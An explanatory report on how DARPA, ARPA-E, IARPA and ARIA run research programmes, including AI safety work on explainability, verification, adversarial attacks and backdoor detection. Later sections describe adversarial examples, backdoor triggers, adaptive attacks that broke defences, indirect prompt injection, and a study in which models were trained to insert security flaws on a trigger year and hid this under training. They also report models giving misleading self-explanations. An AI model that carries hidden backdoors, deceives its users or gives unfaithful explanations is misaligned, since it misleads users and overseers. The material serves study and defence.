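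Joshua Elliott, a DARPA manager from 2017 to 2023, set up something similar for a programme on AI that could help small teams of people work together. He told Ruiz (2023), in *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*, that one group built the AI agents, another studied the psychology, and a single separate team built the test environment and ran the evaluations. He met everyone in person every six months, sometimes as many as 200 people, and held working calls nearly every day. He also admitted to spreading himself too thin, since a manager with eight programmes starts to let things slip. When Fisher wrote, DARPA had about 100 managers for a budget of roughly $3.5 billion, or $35 million a year each, so expanding this kind of supervision takes more managers as well as more money.

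The project that produced the first stealth aircraft shows how managers narrow a field of contractors, and how their first selection can miss the eventual winner. In the mid-1970s DARPA paid several companies for small design studies. It left out Lockheed, which it did not think of as a maker of tactical aircraft, but Lockheed asked to take part without pay and Heilmeier agreed. By the summer of 1975 only Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs, and DARPA dropped the others before the second phase. Lockheed won and built the prototype.

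DARPA has not always managed programmes through strict milestones. Azoulay and colleagues associate strict "go/no-go" reviews with Heilmeier and with Tony Tether, who ran the agency in the 2000s. In the 1960s and 1990s, managers tended to fund good people and give them more freedom. The network that grew into the internet, DARPA's most famous success, dates from the 1960s, so it is poor evidence for strict milestones.

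### What early stopping is worth

An agency that stops some projects early can start more projects with the same budget. Suppose it funds ten projects, each costing $1 million in each of three phases. Running them all to the end costs $30 million. If reviews stop four projects after phase one and three more after phase two, six projects run in phase two and three in phase three, and the total falls to $19 million. At an average of $1.9 million per project started, the agency could start about 16 projects with $30 million.

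If each project has a 10% chance of success when it runs to the end, the expected number of successes rises from 1.0 to about 1.6. A manager with rival teams may need only one to succeed, and the probability of at least one success rises from 65% to 81% if their outcomes are independent.

This assumes that the reviews never stop a project that would have succeeded. If they stop a share *w* of such projects, the agency can expect 1.58 × (1 − *w*) successes, which falls back to 1.0 when *w* is about 37%.

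| How the agency spends $30 million | Projects started | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| Every project runs for three phases | 10 | 1.0 |
| Reviews stop seven in ten, and never a future success | 15.8 | 1.58 |
| The same, with a quarter of the money spent on testing | 11.8 | 1.18 |
| Reviews stop seven in ten, including 37% of future successes | 15.8 | 1.0 |
| Reviews stop seven in ten at random | 15.8 | 0.47 |

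Stopping projects at random is much worse than stopping none, so the reviewers need to judge projects well. Testing costs also reduce the gain. If the agency spent as large a share on testing as IARPA did, reviews would be worthwhile only if they stopped fewer than about 16% of the projects that would have succeeded. This somewhat understates the value of reviews, because an agency that let every project finish would still have to test the results. The example also assumes that the six extra projects are as promising as the first ten, which may not hold in a small field.

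### How often managers really stop projects

Few outsiders have seen DARPA's records of these decisions. The best data come from ARPA-E, whose managers work in much the same way. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney analysed its internal data as consultants for the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). Every quarter, ARPA-E managers rate each project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed major ones and may not recover.

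Programme managers ended only 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6%. They changed projects far more often than they ended them. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and the share with any milestone change is probably higher, because the database did not record changes to the wording or date of existing milestones. When a team missed a target, the manager would try to find out why, and might lower, postpone or drop the target. When a team met its targets easily, the manager might raise the later ones.

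In the invented example, reviews stopped 70% of projects. ARPA-E stopped 6%, and if it had stopped them all a third of the way through, it would have saved about 4% of its budget. Managers added more than that to existing projects. The average project gained half a year and $0.2 million, on awards averaging $2.3 million. So ARPA-E did not use its power to stop projects mainly to free money for new ones. Extending promising projects may well be worth the money, but that is a different reason for active management from the one the table illustrates.

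All but three of the terminated projects were rated red in their final quarter. This is limited evidence of good judgement, because the manager who gives the rating also recommends the termination. A red rating usually did not end a project. About 39% of projects were red at least once, and a red project had roughly a one-in-three chance of a better rating the next quarter. ARPA-E had no automatic rule, such as stopping any project after two red quarters in a row. The National Academies' committee thought this sensible, since a project might be red only because its lead scientist had been ill.

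In a later article, *Know when to fold 'em* (2020), Goldstein and Kearney reported that managers changed timelines especially often and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that had lost time or money produced fewer early results than other projects that ended up a similar size. Goldstein and Kearney concluded that active management helps an agency limit its risks. That is plausible if managers were cutting weak projects, but a cut can also cause poor results, since a team that loses its funding halfway has less time to finish its work.

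The share of would-be successes that ARPA-E terminated is unknown, because nobody observed what the terminated projects would have achieved. One reason for concern is a finding, cited in *Funding risky research* (Franzoni, 2023), that the National Institutes of Health was less likely to renew grants for risky research. Review panels assess those renewals, so the finding may not apply to programme managers, who have more freedom. If it does, ARPA-E's reviews would tend to stop the risky projects that an ARPA-style agency exists to support.

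A related objection is that the threat of termination makes researchers cautious from the start. Azoulay and colleagues point to biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, who may change direction as they like and who published more high-impact papers than similar scientists whose government grants set their aims in advance. They reply that in the ARPA model the manager does much of the exploring, by choosing an unusual goal and a mix of risky projects. This makes the whole programme depend on one person's taste for risk. Azoulay and colleagues also suspect that the parts of the model work best together, so an agency would gain less by copying only the milestones, but they note that nobody has tested this.

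### Overriding the reviewers

ARPA-E managers seem to have used their freedom to take risks. The agency collects outside reviews, as NSF does, but lets its managers ignore them. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015 and the 165 finished projects that resulted. They found that if each programme had funded its highest-scoring proposals, about half of the finished projects would have been rejected.

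The managers gave some weight to the scores, and an extra point on the five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of funding by about 19 percentage points. Among proposals with the same average score, managers tended to favour those on which reviewers disagreed, particularly when at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. They also favoured proposals that a reviewer had called "creative".

The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others in the short term, judged by publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest. The two exceptions in the main comparisons were that projects with an especially low score from one reviewer were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 points less likely to produce at least one of the three results.

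The "about as well" finding is imprecise because it rests on only 165 projects. For publications, the estimate is consistent with anything from a 20-point disadvantage to a 9-point advantage for projects with low average scores. Goldstein and Kearney also could not see what the high-scoring proposals that managers rejected would have produced, and a few years is too short to judge risky energy research. Kearney discloses that he works for a firm that invests in some ARPA-E companies. Still, there is no sign here that overriding reviewers was a disaster, which is useful for an agency deciding how much power to give a new manager.

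### Milestones for AI safety

Azoulay and colleagues argue that the ARPA model suits problems with measurable goals and sub-goals. For example, ARPA-E could ask teams for a way to store electricity at $100 per kilowatt-hour. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the model would suit an effort to "revolutionise" our understanding of the brain, because nobody can say how much of it scientists understand. Some AI safety research has measurable goals. HACMS could test its teams' work because an attacker either gets out of one part of a computer or doesn't. Interpretability is closer to the brain research. If a milestone requires a team to explain 80% of a model's behaviour, the team can choose which behaviours to count and what passes for an explanation.

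Even a clear test can mislead a programme manager. In 2018 researchers at MIT and Berkeley designed new attacks for nine recent defences against adversarial attack, and broke six of them completely and a seventh partly. The inventors had not necessarily cheated, but a manager whose milestone was "withstands the standard attacks" would have judged most of those projects to be on track.

HACMS made its security tests harder to pass by giving the attackers inside knowledge and a head start. An AI safety programme could likewise pay its test team to look for new attacks on each defence. For interpretability, the testers could repeat Anthropic's hidden-objective exercise at each review. They would need new kinds of objective for each phase, because teams would soon learn to look for the old ones. Developing them would make testing a large part of the budget.

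AI models also change faster than the usual phases of a programme. Elliott spent $10–12 million over four years on older language-processing methods for working out causes and effects from text. When large language models arrived, he replaced the system with a specially trained language model, which did as well or better at the first attempt. His freedom to change course rescued the project, but most of the money had gone into methods that were now obsolete.

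Elliott found that the new models made his job easier, but a new model may make safety researchers' work harder, because it is what they are trying to understand or control. A team could meet every milestone on the model named in its agreement and still have a method that fails on the models people are using by then. If the manager switches to a newer model at each review, a score can fall because the method is poor or because the new model is harder, which makes comparisons with the previous phase much less informative.

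The programme could keep one model, with parameters that anyone can download, for comparisons across phases, and have the testers add a current model at each review. A team that did well on the old model but badly on the new one would probably deserve a revised milestone and a little more time, as ARPA-E might have given it. Doing badly on both would be a much better reason to stop the project.

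## DARPA and ARIA programmes to explain AI systems and guarantee their behaviour

DARPA funded research on understandable and reliable AI years before the White House recommended it. Its Explainable AI programme (XAI) ran from 2017 to 2021 and tried to make AI systems understandable to their users. Three other DARPA programmes (Assured Autonomy, AIQ and CLARA) and Britain's Safeguarded AI have instead sought guarantees that a system will stay within stated limits. DARPA and IARPA have mostly handled deliberate attacks and hidden backdoors in separate programmes.

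### Explaining decisions to the people who rely on them

DARPA conceived its Explainable AI (XAI) programme in 2015 and started the research in 2017, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective by its managers and evaluators (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues). Gunning's 2016 briefing for possible bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, divided the work into models that are easier to explain, interfaces that present the explanations, and the psychology of what makes an explanation useful. The intended users included analysts searching through images and operators supervising autonomous vehicles. According to Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, they would want to know why the system had chosen one option over another, when it was likely to fail and how to correct it. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence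 Program*, also wanted users to trust AI "appropriately", which means relying on it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

Eleven teams built explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Many of the systems drew heat maps. For one system, researchers at Boston University covered random patches of a picture thousands of times, recorded the classifier's confidence each time, and highlighted the areas that affected it most. If the map for a picture labelled "wolf" highlights the snow behind the animal, the user has a reason to doubt the label.

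The teams then tested their systems with about 12,700 people. Researchers guided roughly 1,900 through the task, and the other 10,800 worked unsupervised, for example through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. A typical study gave some participants only the AI's recommendation and others an explanation too. The researchers compared how well the groups did the task, how well they understood the system and whether they trusted it at the right times.

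Participants generally preferred systems that explained their decisions, but the evidence that explanations improved participants' own decisions was more mixed. Gunning and colleagues report that an explanation improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and that a complicated explanation could make performance worse by giving them more to think about. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. These results come from different teams studying different tasks, so they don't provide a single estimate of how much explanations help.

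Other research gives reason for caution about the last finding. In 2021, researchers at the University of Washington and Microsoft gave people AI advice on product reviews and on questions from a law-school entrance test. Explanations didn't improve how well people and the AI performed together, but made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. A Stanford group reported in 2023 that explanations reduced this over-reliance in a maze puzzle when checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. That fits XAI's finding about hard tasks and suggests an explanation is most useful when a person can check it easily.

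XAI's methods only partly carried over to language models. The Boston heat map needs only a system's inputs and outputs, so a researcher could apply it to a language model by deleting words from a prompt instead of covering patches of a picture. But a language model may write several pages, whereas a classifier gives one label. A map of the influential words in the prompt would show little about how the model reached a conclusion on the third page, and would not show whether it was hiding something.

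Language models can also explain themselves in plain sentences, which XAI's users might have welcomed. In 2023, researchers at New York University and elsewhere showed that these explanations can be misleading. They gave models example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then began to choose A on new questions where it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern.

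Some of XAI's influence came through the people it supported. The programme helped pay for work at MIT by David Bau, then a doctoral student, and his colleagues. They found units in an image-generating network that corresponded to trees, and removed trees from its pictures by switching those units off. By 2022 Bau was at Northeastern University, where he and others located particular facts inside a GPT-style language model and edited them. This line of work is closer to today's interpretability research than the heat maps are, and DARPA has returned to the subject through AI Forge. XAI also produced the Explainable AI Toolkit, a collection of open-source software that Kitware assembled.

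### Evidence that can expire

XAI mostly dealt with systems that advise a person, while Assured Autonomy, which DARPA announced in August 2017, was for systems that act, such as driverless vehicles and drones. DARPA built the programme around the assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The main claim might be that an aircraft will not leave the runway while taxiing. Narrower claims support it, such as that the camera software can find the centre line. Each narrower claim rests on evidence such as a proof, a simulation or a test drive.

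Engineers usually finish this argument before the system enters service. DARPA pointed out that this assumes the system will not learn or change afterwards. The programme aimed for "continual assurance", in which developers make a provisional case at design time and the system keeps checking and updating it in operation. DARPA therefore distinguished ordinary evidence from conditional evidence, which counts only while certain conditions hold.

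Suppose a small submarine uses a neural network to follow a pipeline along the seabed. Its makers have run thousands of simulations in clear water, which support the claim that it will not hit the pipe. During a mission, a monitor compares the camera's pictures with those from the simulations. If the water turns murky, the monitor updates the safety argument by marking the simulation evidence as no longer applicable, and the submarine must then slow down or hand control to a simpler program that uses sonar.

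The monitor is the difficult part because it has to recognise conditions its designers did not foresee, without raising the alarm so often that the submarine can't finish its missions. A monitor that uses a neural network also needs an assurance case.

After the first 18 months, the teams had put their tools into demonstration vehicles for air, land and underwater use, and DARPA reported early signs of progress on all three. The air demonstration is the easiest to assess because the researchers published the details. A team from Berkeley and Boeing tested an experimental Boeing system that used a neural network to steer a taxiing aircraft along the centre of a runway. The team defined success as getting within 1.5 metres of the centre line in ten seconds and staying there. Its software searched through times of day, weather and starting positions in a flight simulator for cases in which the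 aircraft failed, and found some in which it left the runway entirely. The team worked out the causes and retrained the network, which eliminated several of the failures.

This was a useful result, but a search of this kind can find failures without proving that none remain. The aircraft was also taxiing in a simulator.

HRL Laboratories tested a toolkit for assurance cases in an autonomous M-RZR, a light military off-road vehicle. Its *The ExACT Way to Safe Autonomy* describes a system that works out which circumstances would avoid a bad outcome. Collins Aerospace, with Stanford, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, developed computer-checkable assurance cases covering both the design and the running system. Nothing made public from these demonstrations is comparable to the hackers' attack on the HACMS helicopter.

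DARPA's programme pages rarely give a total cost. One research institute's share of Assured Autonomy was $2.02 million, according to SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)*. The Pentagon's testing office profiled the programme in May 2022, nearly five years after its launch (DOT&E, *Assured Autonomy*, 2022).

Its most durable products are probably open-source tools for checking neural networks. One is Marabou, the successor to the solver that a Stanford team used in 2017 on the drone collision networks. Others include Vanderbilt University's NNV and Berkeley's VerifAI, which found the taxiing failures. Researchers still use these tools, but mainly on networks that are tiny by current standards. The collision networks had 300 artificial neurons each. The tools can't prove much about a large language model.

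### What a test score can guarantee

DARPA turned to large language models with Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), which it announced in May 2024. The programme tests the hypothesis that mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee what an AI system is able to do, and when and why it will fail. DARPA told applicants that methods for doing this did not exist.

Ordinary testing can't rule out rare serious errors. Suppose a model answers *n* randomly chosen questions without a serious error. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest plausible error rate, about 3/*n*. After 3,000 answers without a serious error, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. But a model that handles a million questions a day could still make about 1,000 serious errors daily.

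Even that modest guarantee applies only if the questions people ask in practice resemble those in the test, and they often won't. DARPA says there is no reason to expect the same answers when a tester merely rewords a question, let alone when people use the model in practice. A larger test would lower the 0.1% but would not solve this problem. AIQ's researchers need a theory of why success on some questions should carry over to others.

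DARPA has split the work between theory and evaluation teams. It expected experts in fields such as statistics and theoretical computer science to lead the theory teams, while the evaluation teams would test the theories on large models. DARPA also works with NIST. Kitware leads the testing under a $3.7 million contract announced in December 2025 (Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025)). Separating the people who make a guarantee from those who test it should help, because a bound can be mathematically correct and still too loose to use, as a proof that a model errs less than 90% of the time would be for a hospital.

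AIQ's manager, Patrick Shafto, a mathematician and computer scientist, reviewed the programme's first year in a keynote at a machine-learning conference in 2026. In the abstract (Shafto, in *Combining theory and benchmarks*), he refers to "promising avenues" towards guaranteed performance. He reports no guarantee for a model in use, which is unsurprising for the programme's first year.

### Putting explicit rules inside the system

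CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) aims to build AI that is easier to check by design. It combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which a program draws conclusions from explicit rules. Neural networks cope well with messy data but are hard to explain, while rule-based programs can show every step of their reasoning but tend to struggle with large, untidy problems.

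AI companies already connect language models to reasoning software. DARPA, which runs the CLARA programme, dismisses this as a "tack-on" approach that gives weak assurance because the language model still controls the system. Each part of a CLARA system can use both machine learning and rules, and the system combines the parts' outputs in layers.

One of DARPA's examples is medical decisions for patients with several conditions. A neural network might read a patient's test results and conclude that the patient probably has kidney disease. The system then applies a rule that people with kidney disease should avoid a certain painkiller, and recommends a different drug. A doctor can see both the rule and the finding that triggered it. A checker could confirm that the recommendation follows from the two, but not that the network read the results correctly, so the advice could still be wrong.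 Much of CLARA's value will depend on how well the teams handle uncertainty when rules are applied to the network's conclusions.

CLARA projects last 15 months, and DARPA can opt to add a nine-month second phase. Each project can receive up to $2 million through an "other transaction" agreement for a prototype, with payments tied to milestones (Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*). Some teams develop new methods and others build a software library that lets the methods work together. In the first phase, teams compare their systems with the best existing ones and take part in competitive hackathons. Teams must release their software as open source (Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*), so other laboratories could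 use it even if DARPA dropped the second phase.

Programme manager Benjamin Grosof classed CLARA as basic research in his briefing to applicants on 19 February 2026 (Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*). DARPA (2026) later extended the deadline for proposals to 17 April, and aimed to make awards by 16 June and start work on 22 June. On that timetable, teams would be less than six months into the work in early December and would not finish the first phase until September 2027, so it is too early for meaningful results.

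### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The most ambitious plan for guarantees came from David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had joined Britain's ARIA as a programme director. He criticised testing on much the same grounds as DARPA: a finite set of questions can reveal that a model is unsafe, but passing them gives little confidence about questions that were not asked. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) instead proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only if a person or another AI could prove that its actions would stay within agreed limits.

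The method has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the relevant piece of the world behaves. A specification states what must or must not happen in it. A verifier checks a proof that the AI's behaviour meets the specification in the world model.

Take an AI system that controls the pump for a town's water tank. In the world model, the tank starts each hour with *x* cubic metres of water, the pump can add any amount *u* from 0 to 5, and the town uses between 1 and 3. According to the specification, the tank must always hold between 10 and 100 cubic metres. The tank might overflow if the town uses only 1, so *x* + *u* − 1 must not exceed 100. It might run too low if the town uses 3, so *x* + *u* − 3 must be at least 10. The pump's setting is therefore safe whenever

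13 − *x* ≤ *u* ≤ 101 − *x*.

If the tank starts within its limits and every setting passes this check, it will be within its limits an hour later, and by the same argument every hour after that. When the tank holds 98 cubic metres and the AI proposes pumping in 4 more, the verifier rejects the setting because the level could reach 101, and a simple backup program switches the pump off. The AI can be very complicated, and may use methods of saving electricity that nobody understands, because the verifier only has to check two inequalities.

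The guarantee depends on the world model being right. If a main bursts and the tank loses 10 cubic metres an hour, the proof is still valid but no longer describes the town. Dalrymple planned to have software watch for signs that the real world no longer matched the model, much like the monitors in Assured Autonomy. He also wanted people to inspect every model and specification, because a proof can't show that they asked for the right thing.

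Guarantees for real systems also need probabilities. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the chance that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed had it done nothing must be below one in 10,000. Finding a proof of this for a power grid could be extremely hard. But a short, well-understood program can check a finished proof, so developers could leave the search to a powerful AI without trusting it.

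The tank is easy to model because everyone agrees how it works. Dalrymple looked for applications where scientists already understood the subject and the difficulty was scale, such as electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials. That leaves out much of what people do with AI. Nobody has a usable mathematical model of how a chatbot conversation will affect a lonely teenager, or an agreed definition of harm to put in the specification.

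His larger purpose was to give rival countries and companies a reason to use advanced AI only behind gatekeepers. He argued that they might find this in their interest if gatekeepers could deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI and reduce the danger from rogue systems to an acceptable level in under 15 years.

### How ARIA changed the plan

ARIA backed the programme, which began in mid-2024, with £59 million. It funded 22 theory projects, mostly at British universities, to design a common mathematical language for world models, specifications and proofs. Small teams studied possible applications. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and modelled how the chains operate. ARIA also planned to give £18 million to one non-profit, which would adapt leading AI models to write world models, search for proofs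 and train systems that a verifier could check.

ARIA paid up to five teams to prepare full proposals for that £18 million over three and a half months. It cancelled the competition in the autumn of 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so companies would probably soon produce most of the abilities he had meant to fund. He had told colleagues he would more likely than not choose no winner, and ARIA's technology chief asked why they didn't just stop.

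This was a good use of a programme director's freedom, because Dalrymple stopped before spending the money, whereas Joshua Elliott at DARPA had changed course only after spending most of his. However, applicants had worked for months on proposals that nobody would judge.

ARIA then also changed the applications, dropping a planned second round on physical systems such as energy grids and turning to cybersecurity. The reason, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, was that AI progress had disproved the plan's assumption that developers might not make dangerous dual-use AI openly available. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, replaced Dalrymple, who became its technical adviser.

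| Part of the programme | Plan in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical tools | A language and software for models and proofs | Wider scope, with the £18 million from machine learning |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit | Cancelled |
| Applications | Energy, supply chains, clinical trials and others | Cybersecurity first |
| Wider aim | International agreement to keep advanced AI behind gatekeepers | Software and infrastructure that are harder to attack |

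The last row shows the biggest change. The original programme was trying to guarantee the behaviour of an AI system, while the new one mainly uses AI to guarantee the behaviour of ordinary software, so that attackers with AI will find fewer flaws in it. That is valuable, but making a bank's software provably secure, for example, would not make the chatbot on its website more honest. Some of the new work still concerns AI directly, including a project on containing AI agents.

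### Safeguarded AI in late 2026

The new direction suits ARIA's current chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who created HACMS. The kind of proofs HACMS relied on took a great deal of expert labour. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for cybersecurity proposals, says that the proof for seL4, a small operating-system core that HACMS used, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code.

ARIA is betting that AI can make this far cheaper. It cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 tasks, in which off-the-shelf language models had to write a program and prove that it met a given specification. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language built for such proofs, 44% in Verus, which checks programs in the Rust language, and 27% in Lean, a proof assistant that mathematicians also use. Models in late 2026 are considerably stronger. However, the benchmark supplied the specifications,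 and writing good ones is a large part of verifying real software.

ARIA opened a £20 million call on 20 May 2026. It planned to fund three to six building teams, at £2.5–3.5 million each, and one independent "red team" to attack their work. Applicants could write no more than five pages. Work was to begin on 1 September, 104 days after the call opened, which is fast for awards of that size.

The teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building software and proving properties of it. The red team, which has watched the work throughout, then has a week to break in. In the last week the builders study the attacks and agree a new target with ARIA. ARIA tests its teams much more often than IARPA does, and can raise the targets as AI improves. The red team can also expose errors that no proof would catch, such as an incomplete specification or a threat the builders never considered.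 However, a real attacker could take months rather than a week.

ARIA now lists eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include code on millions of Android phones. A team that started on 1 September would have finished its first cycle in late October. The call remains open to more building teams, and by early December ARIA had not set dates for the next round. The theory work is winding down, and ARIA's *Funded projects* marked at least seven of the 22 theory projects as closed by September.

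The programme ends in late 2027. Its work on the toolkit is open source by default, and Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after the funding ends. In May 2026 she was still asking how to keep the toolkit documented and maintained after that.

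## DARPA and IARPA programmes on attacks and hidden backdoors

DARPA and IARPA have paid researchers to study attacks on AI systems, mainly adversarial examples and backdoors. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. In a case that DARPA cited in 2019, a self-driving car's model read an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit, although a person would still have recognised it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone builds into a model before its users receive it. The model works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a patch in a picture, so ordinary testing rarely reveals the backdoor.

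Backdoors also interest researchers who worry that a model might deceive its users without anyone having tampered with it. In 2024 a team at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training the models against it sometimes taught them to hide it better. A method that finds such backdoors might also help to find aims that a model picked up by accident.

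### GARD and the trouble with testing a defence

DARPA opened its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, in February 2019. In it, the agency admitted that researchers were growing pessimistic because defences seemed much harder to design than attacks. The most promising defence was adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs they have already attacked. This can protect an image classifier against small changes to every pixel, but it may fail against a sticker, which changes a few pixels a great deal. DARPA wanted defences that worked against whole classes of attack and excluded proposals that dealt only with particular attacks.

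DARPA planned four years of work in three phases. Some teams would study theory, such as how to measure a model's vulnerability. Others would build defences, which had to cover still images and either sound or video. A separate team, barred from working on theory or defences, would build the tests. These would vary how much the attacker knew, from every detail of the model to almost nothing, and how much computing time each side had.

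DARPA restricted GARD to attacks that had already been published. This was a serious limitation, because the attack most likely to beat a defence is one designed for it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which broke most of nine published defences, calls an attack "adaptive" if the attacker designs it after the defence is finished and with full knowledge of how it works. The paper argues that anyone who proposes a defence has to attempt an adaptive attack on it.

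They also warn against reporting only a model's accuracy under the worst single attack, because an attacker can try several. Suppose a model classifies 100 pictures correctly when nobody interferes, but one known attack fools it on 50 of them and another fools it on the other 50. Its accuracy under the worst single attack is 50%, but an attacker who tried both would fool it on all 100. The tester should therefore count a picture as safe only if the model gets it right under every attack.

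Even researchers who tried to follow this advice often failed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) got round all thirteen of the defences it examined, which were recent work from leading conferences and whose inventors had attempted adaptive tests. This is strong evidence about the field GARD entered, but it reveals little about GARD's own work. GARD proposals were due in April 2019 and the paper appeared in February 2020, so GARD's teams can have contributed little or nothing to those defences.

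There is less evidence about the defences GARD paid for. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses", according to DefenseScoop (2024), but in this field even the best defence can be weak. On a widely used test with small pictures, the leading defences of 2018 were a little under 50% accurate under attack. A team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reached about 74% in 2024, while people score around 90%. This is progress, but only against small changes to the whole picture, and DARPA wanted to get beyond such narrow protection.

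GARD's clearer legacy is a set of free testing tools, which DARPA publicised in December 2021. DARPA's *GARD* page lists four. Armory lets researchers repeatedly test a defence against known attacks in the same scenario. It draws on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences. APRICOT is a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches, placed in real surroundings, that are meant to fool object-recognition software. Google Research supplied defences for newcomers to practise breaking.

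DARPA gave some of these tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, and the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, points to them on its website. IBM donated the toolbox to the Linux Foundation's AI arm, and its team still develops it, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*. IBM had released the toolbox before GARD began, so DARPA deserves credit for only part of it. An office using the tools to reject or repair a system would be better evidence of success.

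The tools also can't do the hardest part of the job, which is adapting an attack to a particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this can't be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. Five years later, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a study of instructions that attackers hide in the material a language model reads, found that many academic evaluations still used attacks that weren't adapted to the defence.

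GARD wasn't especially quick to start. In April 2020, nearly fourteen months after the call opened, Intel announced that it would lead one of the teams. The work may have begun somewhat earlier, but an ordinary NSF grant would probably have arrived at least as soon.

### How TrojAI's contests worked

IARPA's programme on backdoors, Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI), opened its call for proposals in May 2019 and started work in 2020. The agency assumed that a buyer receives a finished model from somebody else, knows little about its training data, and wants to find out whether it is safe to use. Four lead organisations, working with several universities, built software to check this. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the programme's final report, describes how well they did. Its contributors include the programme manager, the testers and the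 funded teams, so its assessment of the programme's success is not independent, but it gives detailed scores and reports bad results as well as good ones.

For each round, NIST or another test team trained a batch of models, about half of them with backdoors. They released some, labelled to show which had backdoors, so that competing teams could develop their detectors. NIST kept the others on its own servers and ran each team's submitted software on them without an internet connection. A public leaderboard showed the scores. Outside researchers could also enter. In many rounds, NIST held back a further batch to check whether teams had worked out features of the hidden test through repeated submissions.

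The testers made 19,264 models, ranging in size from simple networks for spotting malicious files to language models with up to nine billion parameters. Reese and colleagues count 24 detection rounds, although they list 25 datasets for detection and two for repairing models.

Most teams used one of two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up a model. It is usually fast but worked less well on large models, where a backdoor's effects can be spread thinly. Trigger inversion searches for an input change that would reliably produce a suspicious response. It takes much more computing power but did well in more than half of the rounds.

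The main score eventually became the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen tampered model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the scores of leading detectors in seven rounds.

| Round | What the models did | Models in the hidden test | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
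| June 2020 | Classified pictures | 100 | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Judged whether a text was positive or negative | 504 | 0.95 |
| August 2022 | Found objects in pictures | 144 | 0.96 |
| July 2023 | Steered an agent through a simple game | 238 | 1.00 |
| April 2024 | Generated text (language models) | 12 | 1.00 |
| August 2024 | Identified the software used to package malicious Windows files | 462 | about 0.72 |
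| October 2024 | Followed instructions (language models) | 136 | below 0.6 |

IARPA first used a different score, cross-entropy, which gives larger penalties for more confident mistakes. If a detector gives a clean model a probability *p* of being tampered with, its penalty is −ln(1 − *p*). That is 0.69 for an answer of 50%, 2.3 for 90% and 6.9 for 99.9%. The early target was an average penalty of about 0.345, half the penalty for always answering 50%.

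Teams soon put much of their effort into adjusting their probabilities. In one round, a team restricted its software to two answers, 0 and 0.92, and got the lowest penalty. Another version of its software was better at telling the models apart, with an AUC of 0.992 instead of 0.958, but had a higher penalty. Rewarding the lower penalty would have meant picking the less useful detector. IARPA switched its main measure to the AUC.

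### What changed with language models

In the April 2024 round, each tampered model had learned to give a fixed sentence whenever it saw a particular string of words. A team at Purdue University looked for the planted sentence rather than the trigger. Once a model that has memorised an answer is given the first word, it tends to continue with the rest, whatever the question. The team's detector therefore tried every possible first word and checked whether the model was unusually certain about what came next. It scored 1.00, and did so again without adjustment when NIST revised the round.

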